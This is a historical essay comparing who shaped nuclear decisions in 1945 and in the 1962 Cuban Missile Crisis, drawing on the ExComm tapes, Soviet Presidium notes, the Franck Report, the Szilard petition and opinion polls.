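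The third claim is that Robert Kennedy suggested answering Khrushchev's first letter and ignoring the second. Admirers later called this the "Trollope ploy", after the novelist Anthony Trollope, whose heroines tend to mistake an ambiguous gesture for a marriage proposal. White shows from the transcript that Nitze, Bundy, Sorensen and Stevenson had all made similar suggestions that morning before Robert Kennedy said anything, so the memoir is wrong about who had the idea. It also gives the ploy too much credit, because the reply went to Moscow together with a private promise about the missiles that the reply was supposed to leave out.

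Stern's corrections are sometimes inaccurate too. He rejects the memoir's statement that McNamara became the blockade's strongest advocate early in the first week, and quotes McNamara calling for invasion. McNamara did press for force on 27 October. But on the 20th he presented the blockade to the President and argued against the air strike, so for the first week the memoir is closer to the minutes than Stern is.

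### Whether the advisers helped

Stern argues that Kennedy had no consistent ally and reached a peaceful settlement in spite of his advisers. Kennedy seems to have felt similarly. He told the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, "You will never know how much bad advice I had."

White calls the outcome a team effort, and the events of the first week support this view. Kennedy at first expected to bomb Cuba. McNamara proposed the blockade, Ball compared an air strike to Pearl Harbor, and Thompson explained how a blockade might lead to negotiations. If Kennedy had decided alone on the first day, he might well have ordered the air strike. The days of secrecy gave his advisers time to reconsider and to persuade him.

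Welch and Blight also defend the group, which they think avoided groupthink, the tendency of a close group to agree too soon. But they note that this may hardly have mattered by 27 October if Kennedy was making the important decisions with one or two people. That seems a little too dismissive of the group's role on the last day. The advisers did not persuade Kennedy to refuse a trade, but their objections made him look for one that would do less harm to the alliance, and Rusk found it. They were less useful in judging whether the Jupiters were worth a war, a question Kennedy had to keep raising himself.

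### What would have followed if the majority had prevailed

On 16 October Kennedy and most of his advisers thought the United States should bomb the missiles soon. Fewer missiles would have been ready to fire if the attack came in the next day or two than if it came later. But reconnaissance had not yet found all the sites, so the aircraft would have missed some of them. The attack would probably have had the consequences that McNamara and Kennedy described on the 20th: thousands of dead Soviet soldiers, an invasion, and Soviet action against Berlin.

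The majority's position on 27 October is harder to establish. Sorensen said that morning that practically everyone favoured the terms of Khrushchev's private letter, so a clear majority opposed accepting a public trade. McNamara and Dillon recalled in 1987 that a majority had also favoured military action. Welch and Blight found no such majority in the transcript, where Dillon, McCone, Nitze and Taylor say little and few people sound eager to attack. If the majority against a trade had prevailed, Kennedy would first have sent much the same letter, but without the promise about the Jupiters. War would have become likely only if Khrushchev had refused, and whether he would have is a question about Soviet decisions.

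Estimates of the danger differ widely. Stern, whom Schwarz quotes, thinks nuclear war would have been "the nearly certain outcome" if Robert Kennedy had been President and acted on the views he expressed. Welch and Blight put the chance that the United States would have gone to war at "next to zero", because President Kennedy was prepared to trade. Both are too confident. Robert Kennedy was an adviser who changed his position several times in a week, and he might have been more careful if the decision had been his. Welch and Blight's estimate depends on the President staying in control of events, but the ExComm had agreed on 23 October that McNamara could order retaliation for an attack on a U-2 if the President could not be reached, and on the 27th McNamara wanted to retaliate.

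Kennedy also knew he was being recorded, and the others did not, except possibly his brother. Lincoln's story about the Bay of Pigs suggests that he wanted proof of who had given him which advice. If so, he had a reason to draw his advisers out and to sound prudent himself. Zelikow and May doubt that he performed for the microphones. They argue that he said things that would have damaged him badly in public, expected to control who heard the tapes, and could not know which opinions would look wise later. Their last point is especially strong for 27 October, when a trade might have looked like a humiliating retreat if the crisis had ended differently. His actions that evening were also consistent with what he said in the meetings.

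Kennedy's awareness of the recorder therefore makes it only a little harder to judge what he wanted, but it is a bigger problem when comparing him with his advisers, who were thinking aloud and did not know that anyone would check their words. The tapes also record only Americans, so they cannot establish how the Soviets would have responded to an attack. Nobody in the Cabinet Room knew for certain whether there were nuclear warheads in Cuba.

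## What Soviet records and events in the field add

Kennedy's tapes cannot show what the Soviet leaders wanted, or what their officers were doing in Cuba and at sea. The nearest Soviet equivalent is a set of notes that Vladimir Malin, an aide to Khrushchev, took at meetings of the Presidium, the Communist Party's top committee. They are much less detailed than the tapes. Malin usually listed who attended and who spoke, then jotted down a few phrases, mostly Khrushchev's, so he could easily have left out an objection. Military papers fill some of the gaps. The Russian Ministry of Defence declassified more than thirty in May 2022, and the Wilson Center has published them in English.

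### How the Presidium approved the missiles

Khrushchev raised the idea on 21 May 1962, the day after he finished a visit to Bulgaria. The CPSU Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol 32* (1962) lists 18 people at the meeting and summarises his proposal in a few lines. He wanted a joint defence treaty with Castro and nuclear missiles in Cuba under Soviet command, sent secretly and announced afterwards. The aim was to help Cuba "remain firm", but Malin, who took the notes, also wrote, "This will be an offensive policy." In *Countdown to Armageddon*, a review of Serhii Plokhy's *Nuclear Folly*, Lawrence Freedman doubts that defending Cuba was the only motive. He suspects that Khrushchev also hoped a better nuclear balance would help him elsewhere, including in Berlin. The word "offensive" fits that view, although one word in a summary is weak evidence.

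The Presidium endorsed the proposal on 24 May, according to the CPSU Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol No. 32 (continued)* (1962). The commentary published with the first set of notes takes the need for a second meeting as a hint of resistance. A simpler explanation is that the Presidium was waiting for the military's work. On 21 May Khrushchev had asked the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, and the commander of the missile forces, Sergei Biryuzov, to make calculations, and the military plan is dated 24 May.

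*Blundering on the brink* (Radchenko and Zubok, 2023) reconstructs the operation from the newly opened papers, and Vandenbroeck's *When The Past Does Not Go Away* closely retells that article. The plan was for 60 ballistic missiles (36 medium-range R-12s and 24 longer-range R-14s), with about 44,000 troops and 1,800 construction specialists. Khrushchev wrote his agreement at the top, and 15 other leaders signed below. By this account, he wanted to ensure that none of them could disown the operation if it failed. Kennedy may have had a similar reason for recording his advisers.

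One member of the Presidium, Anastas Mikoyan, did object, according to HistoryNet's review of Plokhy's book. He told Khrushchev that the Americans would easily find the launchers because Cuba's sparse palm cover could not hide them. He expected the Americans to bomb the sites and kill Soviet soldiers, and asked what Moscow would do then. Khrushchev eventually told him, "Let's not talk about it anymore," and said they would ask Castro and then decide.

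### The palm trees

Biryuzov went to Cuba at the end of May, disguised as an agricultural expert, to put the offer to Castro. He was an artilleryman who knew little about missiles, and according to Radchenko and Zubok he told Khrushchev on his return that palm trees would hide them. On 10 June Sharaf Rashidov, the delegation's nominal head, told the Presidium about the trip, and Biryuzov also spoke. The CPSU Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol 35* (1962) records Khrushchev as concluding, "I think that we will win this operation." The members approved a draft resolution and asked two colleagues to examine the proposals "from a practical standpoint". Mikoyan is not among the 21 people listed as present.

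Aleksei Dementyev, the Soviet military adviser in Cuba, also gave a warning that month. According to Vandenbroeck, Dementyev began to say at a meeting with Khrushchev that nobody could hide missiles from American U-2s, and Malinovsky kicked him under the table.

In July Igor Statsenko, who commanded the missile division, flew over the chosen areas and saw the problem for himself. His report for the 51st Missile Division (1962), written that December, records about 50 palms to a hectare, 12 to 15 metres apart, with crowns three or four metres wide, covering a sixteenth of the ground (which is correct for four-metre crowns). His teams inspected 151 areas on foot to find ten launch sites. They thought three areas particularly suitable, but did not get permission to use them. Moscow twice refused requests to relocate sites, in some cases because the new sites were under international air routes,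 and in others because they did not match the general staff's directive.

Statsenko had a motive for blaming the terrain and the planners, since the Americans had discovered his missiles. But he and his colleagues had raised the problem in July, before the discovery. Radchenko and Zubok write that the news "apparently never reached Khrushchev". That can be true only of the July survey's findings. If Plokhy's account is right, Mikoyan, a member of the Presidium, had raised the essential objection with Khrushchev in May, and Khrushchev had cut him off. Better reporting from Cuba might have given Mikoyan's argument more weight, but Khrushchev would still have had to reopen a decision that he and 15 others had signed.

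Graham Allison and Philip Zelikow had earlier attributed the poor camouflage to army routines designed for places where missiles did not need to be hidden. Radchenko and Zubok reply that the officers in Cuba understood the danger but an over-centralised command ignored them. The two explanations overlap, because a staff that rejects a better site for not matching its directive is also following a routine. Statsenko's report adds that his men were working day and night to meet the deadline for readiness and had no time to finish the camouflage. Their nets were also the wrong colour for Cuba.

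### How Khrushchev decided to withdraw

When the Presidium met on the evening of 22 October, its members knew that Kennedy was about to make an announcement, but not what it would be. The CPSU Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol 60* (1962) shows Khrushchev already alarmed. He said that he had wanted to "intimidate and restrain" the United States, not start a war, but now "they can attack, and we will respond". He considered several responses, including using tactical (short-range battlefield) nuclear weapons against an American landing while holding back the missiles that could reach the United States. Malinovsky suggested waiting until one in the morning, to avoid giving the Americans grounds for using nuclear weapons. The text of Kennedy's speech, which announced a blockade, arrived at about that time.

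In *Night session of the presidium of the Central Committee, 22-23 October 1962*, Aleksandr Fursenko credits Mikoyan with calming Khrushchev and discrediting Malinovsky that night, and finds it hard to imagine a good outcome without him. Malin's notes do not support so strong a claim, but they are too sparse to refute it. They list Mikoyan among the speakers without recording what he said, and the only suggestion to wait that they record came from Malinovsky.

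The next morning the Presidium ordered most of the ships still on their way to turn back. A review of *Nuclear Folly* in The American Scholar says that Khrushchev told the ships carrying missiles and warheads to speed up, but that can apply only to the few that were close to Cuba. One of them, the *Aleksandrovsk*, was carrying nuclear warheads and went to the nearest port. The Presidium also decided, "Let the four submarines move ahead."

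By 25 October Khrushchev was ready to give up the missiles. The CPSU Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol 61* (1962) records his terms, under which the Americans would promise not to touch Cuba, and the Soviet Union would dismantle the sites and let United Nations inspectors check. The protocol does not mention Turkey. Six colleagues spoke, and Malin summed up their view as "a correct and reasonable tactic". Kennedy received this offer in a letter on the evening of the 26th.

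The second letter's demand about Turkey had puzzled the ExComm, and the CPSU Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol 62* (1962) explains it. On the 27th Khrushchev thought that the Americans would probably not attack, though he could not guarantee it. If he could also get rid of the American bases in Turkey and Pakistan, he said, "we will end up victorious". Everyone supported him, and he dictated the letter, leaving out Pakistan. He had it broadcast at 5 p.m. (10 a.m. in Washington), apparently without much thought for how hard it would be for Kennedy to accept a public demand.

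Khrushchev had lost that confidence by the next day. According to the CPSU Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol 63* (1962), he reported that Soviet forces had orders to retaliate if attacked, and then said, "We agree to dismantle the missile installations." In the meantime, an American aircraft had been lost over Cuba, and Castro had asked him to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if it invaded. Khrushchev later recalled that when he and his colleagues heard Castro's message, they sat in silence and "looked at one another for a long time".

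It is less clear how much Robert Kennedy's talk with the Soviet ambassador affected the decision. Freedman thinks its urgency mattered but the promise about the Jupiters did not, because Khrushchev could not use a secret promise politically. But the notes list the ambassador's report only in a later session on the 28th, after Khrushchev had announced the withdrawal to his colleagues and dictated his letter. Khrushchev may have seen the report before the Presidium discussed it. Either way, Freedman seems right that the promise was not essential, since Khrushchev had offered on the 25th to withdraw the missiles without it.

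The attendance lists for these meetings have between 12 and 22 names, so the Presidium was no smaller than the group around Kennedy. But it left Khrushchev much freer. He made the proposal in May, the offer of 25 October and the demand of 27 October, and the notes record no open opposition to any of them. This freedom let him launch the operation in May with hardly any scrutiny, though it also helped him to retreat quickly in October. Kramer (1995), in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, finds no sign that Moscow told its East European allies about the missiles before the Americans revealed them, or consulted them about the withdrawal.

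### What the ExComm did not know

Kennedy's advisers discussed an invasion of Cuba without knowing what the invaders would face. Historians can now use Soviet papers and later disclosures to compare what the advisers believed with what was there.

| Subject | American belief in October 1962 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet personnel in Cuba | About 4,000 (The American Scholar); at most about 10,000 (Arms Control Wonk) | About 42,000 (Vandenbroeck) |
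| Warheads for the R-12 missiles | No sign of any | 36, with 36 usable missiles (51st Missile Division) |
| R-12s ready on 20 October | Sixteen missiles, about 18 hours from firing | One regiment with eight launchers, 24 hours from firing |
| R-12s ready on 27 October | Not known exactly | All 24 launchers, 10 to 16 hours from firing |
| Tactical nuclear weapons | Not expected | More than a dozen nuclear cruise missiles available on 27 October (The American Scholar) |

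The two American troop estimates come from different reviews of Plokhy's book. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis* gives an upper limit, while The American Scholar gives a single figure, so both reviews may be accurate. Even the upper limit was only about a quarter of the true number. Statsenko's missile division alone had 7,956 people in Cuba, nearly twice the lower estimate.

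The tactical weapons would have mattered even more. They included coastal cruise missiles and short-range rockets, which could have destroyed an invasion fleet or a beachhead. The *Aleksandrovsk* brought 44 cruise-missile warheads, each equivalent to about 14,000 tons of TNT, roughly the power of the Hiroshima bomb. It also brought 24 much larger warheads for R-14 missiles that never arrived. McNamara learned only in 1992, at a conference in Havana, that nuclear warheads had already been in Cuba when the Americans discovered the missiles.

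Accounts differ on who could have ordered the use of the nuclear weapons in Cuba. Vandenbroeck reports that commanders there had no authority to fire missiles at the United States without an order from Moscow, and doubts that they could use the tactical weapons without one either. After the night meeting of 22–23 October, Moscow told General Issa Pliev, the commander of all Soviet forces on the island, not to use either kind of nuclear weapon without its order. Freedman thinks the garrison would probably have used its short-range weapons against an invasion. The two claims are compatible, because Moscow might have given the order, as Khrushchev had considered doing on the night of 22–23 October if the Americans landed. Pliev's officers might also have used the weapons without an order if they were losing and could not reach Moscow, but nobody can know whether they would have.

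Some of what the ExComm did not know would have strengthened the case for an air strike. The warheads were in a central depot, 110 kilometres from one R-12 regiment, 150 from another and 480 from the third. Until the night of 26–27 October, when Soviet troops took warheads to the most distant regiment, the first launch would have come most of a day after a Soviet decision to fire. Vandenbroeck's account acknowledges that the advisers who wanted an attack could have used this in their argument. But full information would also have greatly weakened their case for the invasion that was likely to follow.

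### The aircraft of 27 October

A Soviet missile shot down the American U-2 that Major Rudolf Anderson was flying over Cuba. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had ordered this, but the sources disagree about who did. The review in The American Scholar blames a panicking battery commander who disobeyed his superiors. Arms Control Wonk also says the attack broke standing orders, but according to Vandenbroeck, senior Soviet officers in Cuba gave the order. Statsenko's report contradicts itself. In one place he credits the Cuban army with shooting down the aircraft, and in another he credits the Soviet air defences, which had received permission to switch on their radar only the day before, on 26 October.

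Malinovsky told Khrushchev that the attack was necessary to stop the Americans from photographing Soviet positions. According to Vandenbroeck, Malinovsky showed no awareness that it might lead to war. The officers in Cuba had unknowingly nearly set off the reprisal that the ExComm had planned on 23 October, but Kennedy postponed it.

On the same day, another U-2, sampling Arctic air for radioactivity, lost its way and entered Soviet airspace. American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles took off from Alaska to protect it. The Soviet military tracked the U-2, and some people in the Kremlin suspected it was scouting for a nuclear attack, but it got out safely. Again, neither leader had intended the incident.

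### Submarine B-59

The four submarines that the Presidium had told to move ahead each carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead. Burr and Blanton (2002) point out in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the American navy, which was hunting the submarines near the quarantine line, did not know this. On 27 October, American ships dropped practice depth charges around one of them, B-59, to make it surface. The charges did not feel like practice to the crew. Some compartments were at 45 to 50 degrees Celsius, the batteries were running low, and the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have started.

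The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, and appears in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). Orlov remembered Savitsky shouting that they would die but would sink all the Americans. He said Savitsky then controlled his anger and decided to surface after consulting Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer also on board, and Ivan Maslennikov, the political officer. In the more popular version, Savitsky ordered his men to prepare the torpedo and Arkhipov overruled him.

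Plokhy adds a second episode, after B-59 had surfaced. An American aircraft flew low over it, dropping flares and firing tracer rounds, and Savitsky ordered an emergency dive to fire the torpedo. According to The American Scholar, a signals officer got his lamp stuck in the hatch and blocked Savitsky's way, which gave both men time to see the destroyer *Cony* flashing an apology. In Arms Control Wonk's version, Arkhipov stayed on the bridge, read the apology and passed it on to Savitsky, who then had the torpedo doors closed. Three officers had supposedly agreed to vote before using the weapon, but Plokhy does not confirm that they did so.

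Arkhipov spoke publicly about the incident only once, at a Moscow conference in 1997. The National Security Archive (2022), which published his talk in English, concludes that it "implicitly confirms" the reports of an extraordinary situation on board. That is weaker than a direct statement that he stopped a launch. All this testimony came 35 years or more after the event, and Arkhipov had died by the time Orlov's account appeared in Mozgovoi's book.

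The accounts agree that Savitsky was under extreme pressure, had a nuclear torpedo and did not fire it. They disagree about whether he was close to firing or only lost his temper for a moment, and about whether Arkhipov, the apology or his own second thoughts stopped him. Orlov describes an angry outburst followed by a consultation, which is disturbing but less alarming than the claim that only a jammed lamp kept Savitsky from starting a nuclear war.

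### Luck, and what the two leaders controlled

Plokhy writes that Kennedy and Khrushchev avoided nuclear war "after making almost every mistake conceivable". Martin Sherwin, who had earlier written about Truman and the bomb, also attributes the outcome to luck in *Gambling with Armageddon*. The lawyer Theodore Voorhees disagrees in *The Silent Guns of Two Octobers*. According to The American Scholar's summary, he thinks there was never much danger because both leaders had matters under control and were equally determined to avoid a war. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war "between one out of three and even", according to the Belfer Center's *Plokhy's New Cuban Missile Crisis Book Offers Glimpse Into the Minds*. His estimate was an impression, and he did not know about the tactical weapons or the torpedoes.

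Freedman calls Plokhy's sentence "somewhat hyperbolic", since it is easy to think of mistakes that nobody made, above all an early American attack. The Presidium notes also support Voorhees on what the leaders wanted. Khrushchev worried about war before he had read Kennedy's speech, turned ships back the next morning, and offered to withdraw two days later. Plokhy does not really deny this, and writes that both men's fear of nuclear weapons kept the crisis from becoming a war. He and Voorhees therefore differ less about the leaders' intentions than about whether good intentions were enough to prevent war.

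The incidents of 27 October test that in different ways. After Anderson's aircraft was shot down, Kennedy still had to decide whether to retaliate, and he chose to wait. The stray U-2 could have led to war only if Soviet leaders had treated it as the start of an attack. In both cases a leader's caution could still prevent war, as Voorhees would expect. On B-59, however, a few officers might have used a nuclear weapon without asking either leader. This is the best example for those who emphasise luck, but it also has the weakest evidence.

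The leaders' ignorance is a more serious problem for Voorhees's argument than the submarine incident. A leader who is determined to avoid nuclear war has to know which of his options might cause one. If Kennedy had approved an invasion, he would have done so believing that perhaps 10,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba and that they had no tactical nuclear weapons. He could have meant to fight a limited conventional war and ended up in a nuclear one. Khrushchev had made a similar error in May, when he approved an operation that was meant to be secret but could not be kept that way.

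The leaders' decisions still mattered. Kennedy's choice of a blockade gave Khrushchev time to retreat, and the order to Pliev made a nuclear response to a landing less likely. But each leader had also created some of the risks he then had to manage. Khrushchev had sent nuclear weapons to a place where he could not supervise the officers in charge of them, and Kennedy's quarantine brought American destroyers into contact with Soviet submarines. Only a few people in Washington and Moscow had the authority to start or end the confrontation, but on 27 October peace also depended on air-defence officers in Cuba, a lost pilot and the captain of B-59.

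## What people outside the two circles wanted

Whether a wider circle would have chosen better in 1945 or 1962 depends a lot on who would have been added. The leaders could have brought in more experts, more elected politicians (from their own countries or allied ones), or the public. People in each group left some record of what they wanted, although most had little time to think about it or did not know the main facts.

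### Bohr's plan

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and became a consultant to the bomb project. He expected the Soviet Union to build its own bomb before long. He wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin that the project existed, without technical details, while the three countries were still allies and before a bomb was ready. Bohr thought that if Stalin first heard of the weapon when it exploded, he would take it as a threat and distrust any later offer to control it jointly.

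Bohr met Churchill in May 1944, and the meeting went badly. Roosevelt met him in August and seemed sympathetic. But in September the two leaders signed a note at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, that rejected the idea of telling the world about the project as a step toward international control. It also called for inquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

Stalin already knew of the project from his spies, so Bohr's plan would have given little away, but it would also have told him little except that his allies were willing to be open with him. Nobody can know whether he would then have accepted inspectors. Some insiders shared Bohr's concern. The historians Martin Sherwin and James Hershberg, whom Burr cites, think Bush and Conant wrote their warning of September 1944 to counter Roosevelt's "cavalier" belief that America and Britain could keep a monopoly.

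### The Franck Report

On 2 June 1945 Arthur Compton told the staff of the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago about the Interim Committee's findings, according to *The Franck Report and Its Critics*. The laboratory had finished most of its work for the bomb, so its scientists had time to worry about the consequences. Seven of them, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, completed a report nine days later. One of the seven, J. C. Stearns, had surveyed Japanese cities for the Target Committee.

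Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, did not claim any authority on international policy. They wrote as "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" of which everyone else was unaware. Their argument went as follows:

1. The United States could not keep its lead through secrecy or by buying up uranium. Scientists elsewhere knew the basic physics, the Russians could catch up within a few years, and so large a country as the Soviet Union almost certainly had uranium.
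2. Having more bombs than an enemy would not protect American cities, because atomic weapons gave a great advantage to whoever attacked first. The only defence without an agreement was to scatter the country's industry and people.
3. An agreement was possible, since every great power had reason to fear nuclear war. What the powers lacked was trust in each other.
4. A sudden attack on Japan would destroy that trust. Other countries would not believe that a nation which had secretly built such a weapon and used it without warning wanted to abolish it.
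5. The United States should therefore first show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations (then the wartime alliance) in a desert or on a barren island. It could still use the bomb on Japan later if those countries and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.
6. If an agreement was unlikely anyway, the arms race would begin with the first public explosion. In that case, the United States should put off even a demonstration and use the time to increase its lead.

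The sixth step makes the case against an early attack independent of any hope for an agreement. But it fits badly with the first, because if secrecy could not last, a delay might gain very little. Franck and colleagues partly recognised this, conceding that a delay could be a mistake if leaks started a race while the American programme was short of public support.

They wrote very little about the war itself. They doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to fight, and mentioned the American lives an attack might save mainly to say that other considerations might outweigh them. They did not discuss what the United States should do if Japan ignored the demonstration and America's allies refused to approve an attack. In the note he attached to the report, Compton similarly objected that it left out the lives that using the bomb would probably save. The objection is fair, although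 the Interim Committee had not compared the bomb with other ways of ending the war either.

Franck and his colleagues were right about the arms race. They estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

According to the Nuclear Museum, Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, but one of Stimson's aides kept him from seeing the Secretary by falsely saying Stimson was away. The Scientific Panel gave its contrary opinion four days later. A military censor later altered Franck's report in ink, even in the original. The scientists had written that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone", and the censor replaced this with a milder phrase about tactical considerations.

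The scientists wanted a decision by the country's highest political leaders, not a public vote. But the demonstration they proposed would have ended the secrecy, and they saw it as an advantage that the government could then consider opinion at home and abroad before deciding whether to attack.

### The petition and the Chicago poll

Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, had helped persuade Roosevelt in 1939 to take an interest in atomic weapons. He now tried to reach Truman with a petition. According to Mitchell's *The First Nuclear Protest*, in the first version, dated 3 July 1945, he called atomic bombs "a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and asked the President not to use them in the present phase of the war. In a letter the next day to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos (*Szilard petition, cover letter*, 1945), he reminded them that people were condemning Germans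 for not protesting against the Nazis.

The final version was milder. Szilard (1945), in *A Petition to the President of the United States*, conceded on 17 July that atomic attacks "may very well be an effective method of warfare". He and his co-signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. If Japan did refuse, they asked him to make the decision himself, in light of all the moral responsibilities involved. The petition does not ask for a demonstration.

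The National Archives transcription of Szilard's petition names 70 signers, including Szilard, which makes it more reliable than another published text that mentions 68. The signers ranged from Eugene Wigner, a leading theoretical physicist, to junior chemists and research assistants. Only two of the Franck committee's seven members signed, Szilard and J. J. Nickson.

The petition went from Szilard to Compton, then to Groves's deputy Kenneth Nichols, and then to Groves, who did not send it on to Stimson's office until August, about a week after the strike order was issued. An assistant there filed it. The Nuclear Museum says this was because Stimson was still in Europe with Truman, but Stimson was back in Washington by 30 July, though Truman was still away.

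The petition might not have changed much even if Truman had read it. The Allies published surrender terms at Potsdam on 26 July, and Japan did not accept them. Truman could have argued that this met the petition's first request, although the terms did not mention the Emperor and gave little detail. The second request, that he personally weigh the use of the bomb, would have been harder to satisfy.

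Compton also had Farrington Daniels, the laboratory's director, poll the Chicago scientists. Section chiefs showed the questions to people individually, and each person put the number of their preferred option in an envelope. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) contains the results.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
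| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly, but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

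The vote probably took place on Thursday, July 12. The published text dates it to "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but that day was a Wednesday, and Ptak (2008) states that the poll came before the test in New Mexico. Daniels did not poll the Argonne Laboratory or the Patent Division, and about two-thirds of the remaining academic staff voted.

Compton later emphasised that 87 per cent of voters accepted military use, at least as a last resort, but 85 per cent also chose something other than immediate use in the most effective way. The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", is hard to interpret because nobody defined it. Some voters may have imagined an explosion over a naval base, and others an attack on one city before attacks on many. They had an afternoon to choose and no meeting where they could ask what it meant. The poll is good evidence that the Chicago scientists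 were uneasy about the Interim Committee's advice, but not that they agreed on an alternative.

The vote also covered only one laboratory. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer discouraged Edward Teller from circulating Szilard's petition, and nobody held a comparable vote there. The Scientific Panel, which included the head of the Chicago project, leaned towards military use. Including more scientists would probably have led to a longer discussion of a demonstration and of the Soviet Union, but the outcome could have depended on which scientists were included.

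### The Joint Chiefs of Staff

On the morning of 19 October 1962, Kennedy met the military experts closest at hand, the Joint Chiefs. They were Taylor, the chairman, and the heads of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines. They recommended a surprise air strike, followed by a blockade and an invasion. Curtis LeMay of the Air Force, the bluntest of them, called a blockade alone "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich". He thought it would give the Soviets time to hide the missiles and would lead to war anyway.

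LeMay also thought that the Soviets would not retaliate in Berlin if the United States made clear that it would fight for the city. Kennedy did not believe that they could watch the Americans kill a large number of Russians and do nothing. Their main disagreement was about Soviet politics, on which the Chiefs had no special knowledge. The Chiefs knew much more about what a bombing raid could hit, but even on military questions they lacked important facts. They did not know about the tactical nuclear weapons that an invasion force would have faced.

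The Chiefs still wanted a strike three days after learning about the missiles, when several of Kennedy's civilian advisers had moved towards a blockade. Lack of time therefore does not explain their advice. Adding experts in 1945 would have brought in people who wanted more restraint than the Interim Committee, at least if they came from Chicago, whereas giving the Chiefs more weight in 1962 would have made an attack more likely.

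### Allied governments

Under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, neither Britain nor the United States could use the bomb against a third country without the other's consent. On 21 June 1945 the Interim Committee recommended revoking this clause, which suggests that its members saw Britain's veto as a nuisance rather than a useful check.

The clause was still in force when Britain consented on 4 July, but it made no difference. Churchill approved without taking the matter to the full cabinet, and the British did not study the alternatives separately. In practice, requiring the British government's consent added only one more man to the decision, and he knew the secret and had favoured the project for years. In his memoirs, Churchill recalled "unanimous, automatic, unquestioned agreement" when the leaders discussed the bomb at Potsdam.

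In 1962 the allies had no veto, and Kennedy told them of his choice only after he had made it. The British ambassador heard on 21 October, and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan received a message that night. Dean Acheson flew to Paris and saw President Charles de Gaulle on the 22nd, a few hours before Kennedy's speech. De Gaulle asked whether he had come to consult or to inform. Acheson said to inform, and de Gaulle gave his support. John Diefenbaker, the Canadian prime minister, had about two hours' notice and then waited two days before putting his forces on full alert.

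Consulting the allies would have pushed Kennedy in different directions. Turkey opposed a trade for the Jupiters, but on 26 October Macmillan offered to immobilise the 60 American-made Thor missiles in Britain if that would help Khrushchev save face. So an important ally was already considering an exchange when most of the ExComm were warning Kennedy that his allies would never forgive one.

### Congress

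In 1945 a handful of congressional leaders knew about the bomb project because they had to approve its funding, but nobody asked them how to use the weapon. On 7 August, the day after Hiroshima, Senator Richard Russell of Georgia telegraphed Truman to urge him to keep attacking until the Japanese begged to surrender, using conventional and fire bombs if there were not enough atomic ones. Truman replied with the letter about his reluctance to wipe out "whole populations".

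Russell was still in the Senate seventeen years later, as chairman of its Armed Services Committee. Congress had already passed a resolution that declared the United States ready to use force against a military threat from Cuba and left the choice of means to the President. The vote was 86 to 1 in the Senate and 384 to 7 in the House. On 22 October Kennedy called about twenty congressional leaders back from the election campaign and told them about the missiles and the blockade, about two hours before he told the country.

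Russell thought a blockade was too weak and argued for an invasion. J. William Fulbright, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, agreed, even though he had opposed the Bay of Pigs landing in 1961. Fulbright considered a blockade the worst choice because it might force a direct clash with Soviet ships, whereas an attack on Cuba would not be an attack on the Soviet Union. Kennedy pointed out that an invasion would kill the Russians who manned the missile sites.

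The congressional leaders had only just heard the news, so their reaction is weak evidence that Congress would have started a war. On the first day, Kennedy and most of his advisers had also expected to bomb Cuba, but the advisers then had several days to change their minds, while the congressional leaders had about an hour. According to Robert Kennedy's memoir, the President noticed the resemblance after the meeting. Fulbright later complained in *The Arrogance of Power* (1966) that the meeting had been a briefing and not a consultation. He had had to guess at the situation, and wrote that he might have recommended something else if he had known the facts that came out afterwards.

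Perhaps Russell would still have argued for an invasion after a week of discussion, as his 1945 telegram might suggest. But Fulbright's main argument rested on a mistake about who was at the sites, and a longer meeting could have corrected it.

### The public in 1945 and 1962

Pollsters could not ask the public about a secret weapon, but they did ask about surrender terms. In June 1945 Gallup asked Americans what should happen to the Emperor after the war. A third wanted him executed, and most of the rest who had an opinion wanted him tried, imprisoned or exiled. Only about 7 per cent wanted to leave him alone or rule through him. Truman therefore had grounds for telling his advisers on 18 June that he could not change public opinion on unconditional surrender. A public vote that month would probably have blocked the main concession that Grew proposed, although a president could have changed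 some minds by explaining what it might save.

In a Gallup poll taken after the bombing, 85 per cent of respondents approved of "using the new atomic bomb on Japanese cities" and 10 per cent disapproved. Gallup (2005) dates the poll to 10–15 August, and a later Gallup article dates it to 24–29 August. Either way, Japan had offered to surrender or was about to, and respondents could see that the bomb had worked, or seemed to have. They did not yet know much about what it had done to people.

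A *Fortune* survey published that November gave people more choice. It appears in Jackson (1945), in *The Quarter's Polls*.

| View of the use of the bomb | Share |
|---|---|
| The United States should not have used any | 4.5% |
| It should have dropped one on an unpopulated region first, and one on a city only if Japan did not surrender | 13.8% |
| It should have used two on cities, as it did | 53.5% |
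| It should have quickly used many more before Japan had a chance to surrender | 22.7% |
| Don't know | 5.5% |

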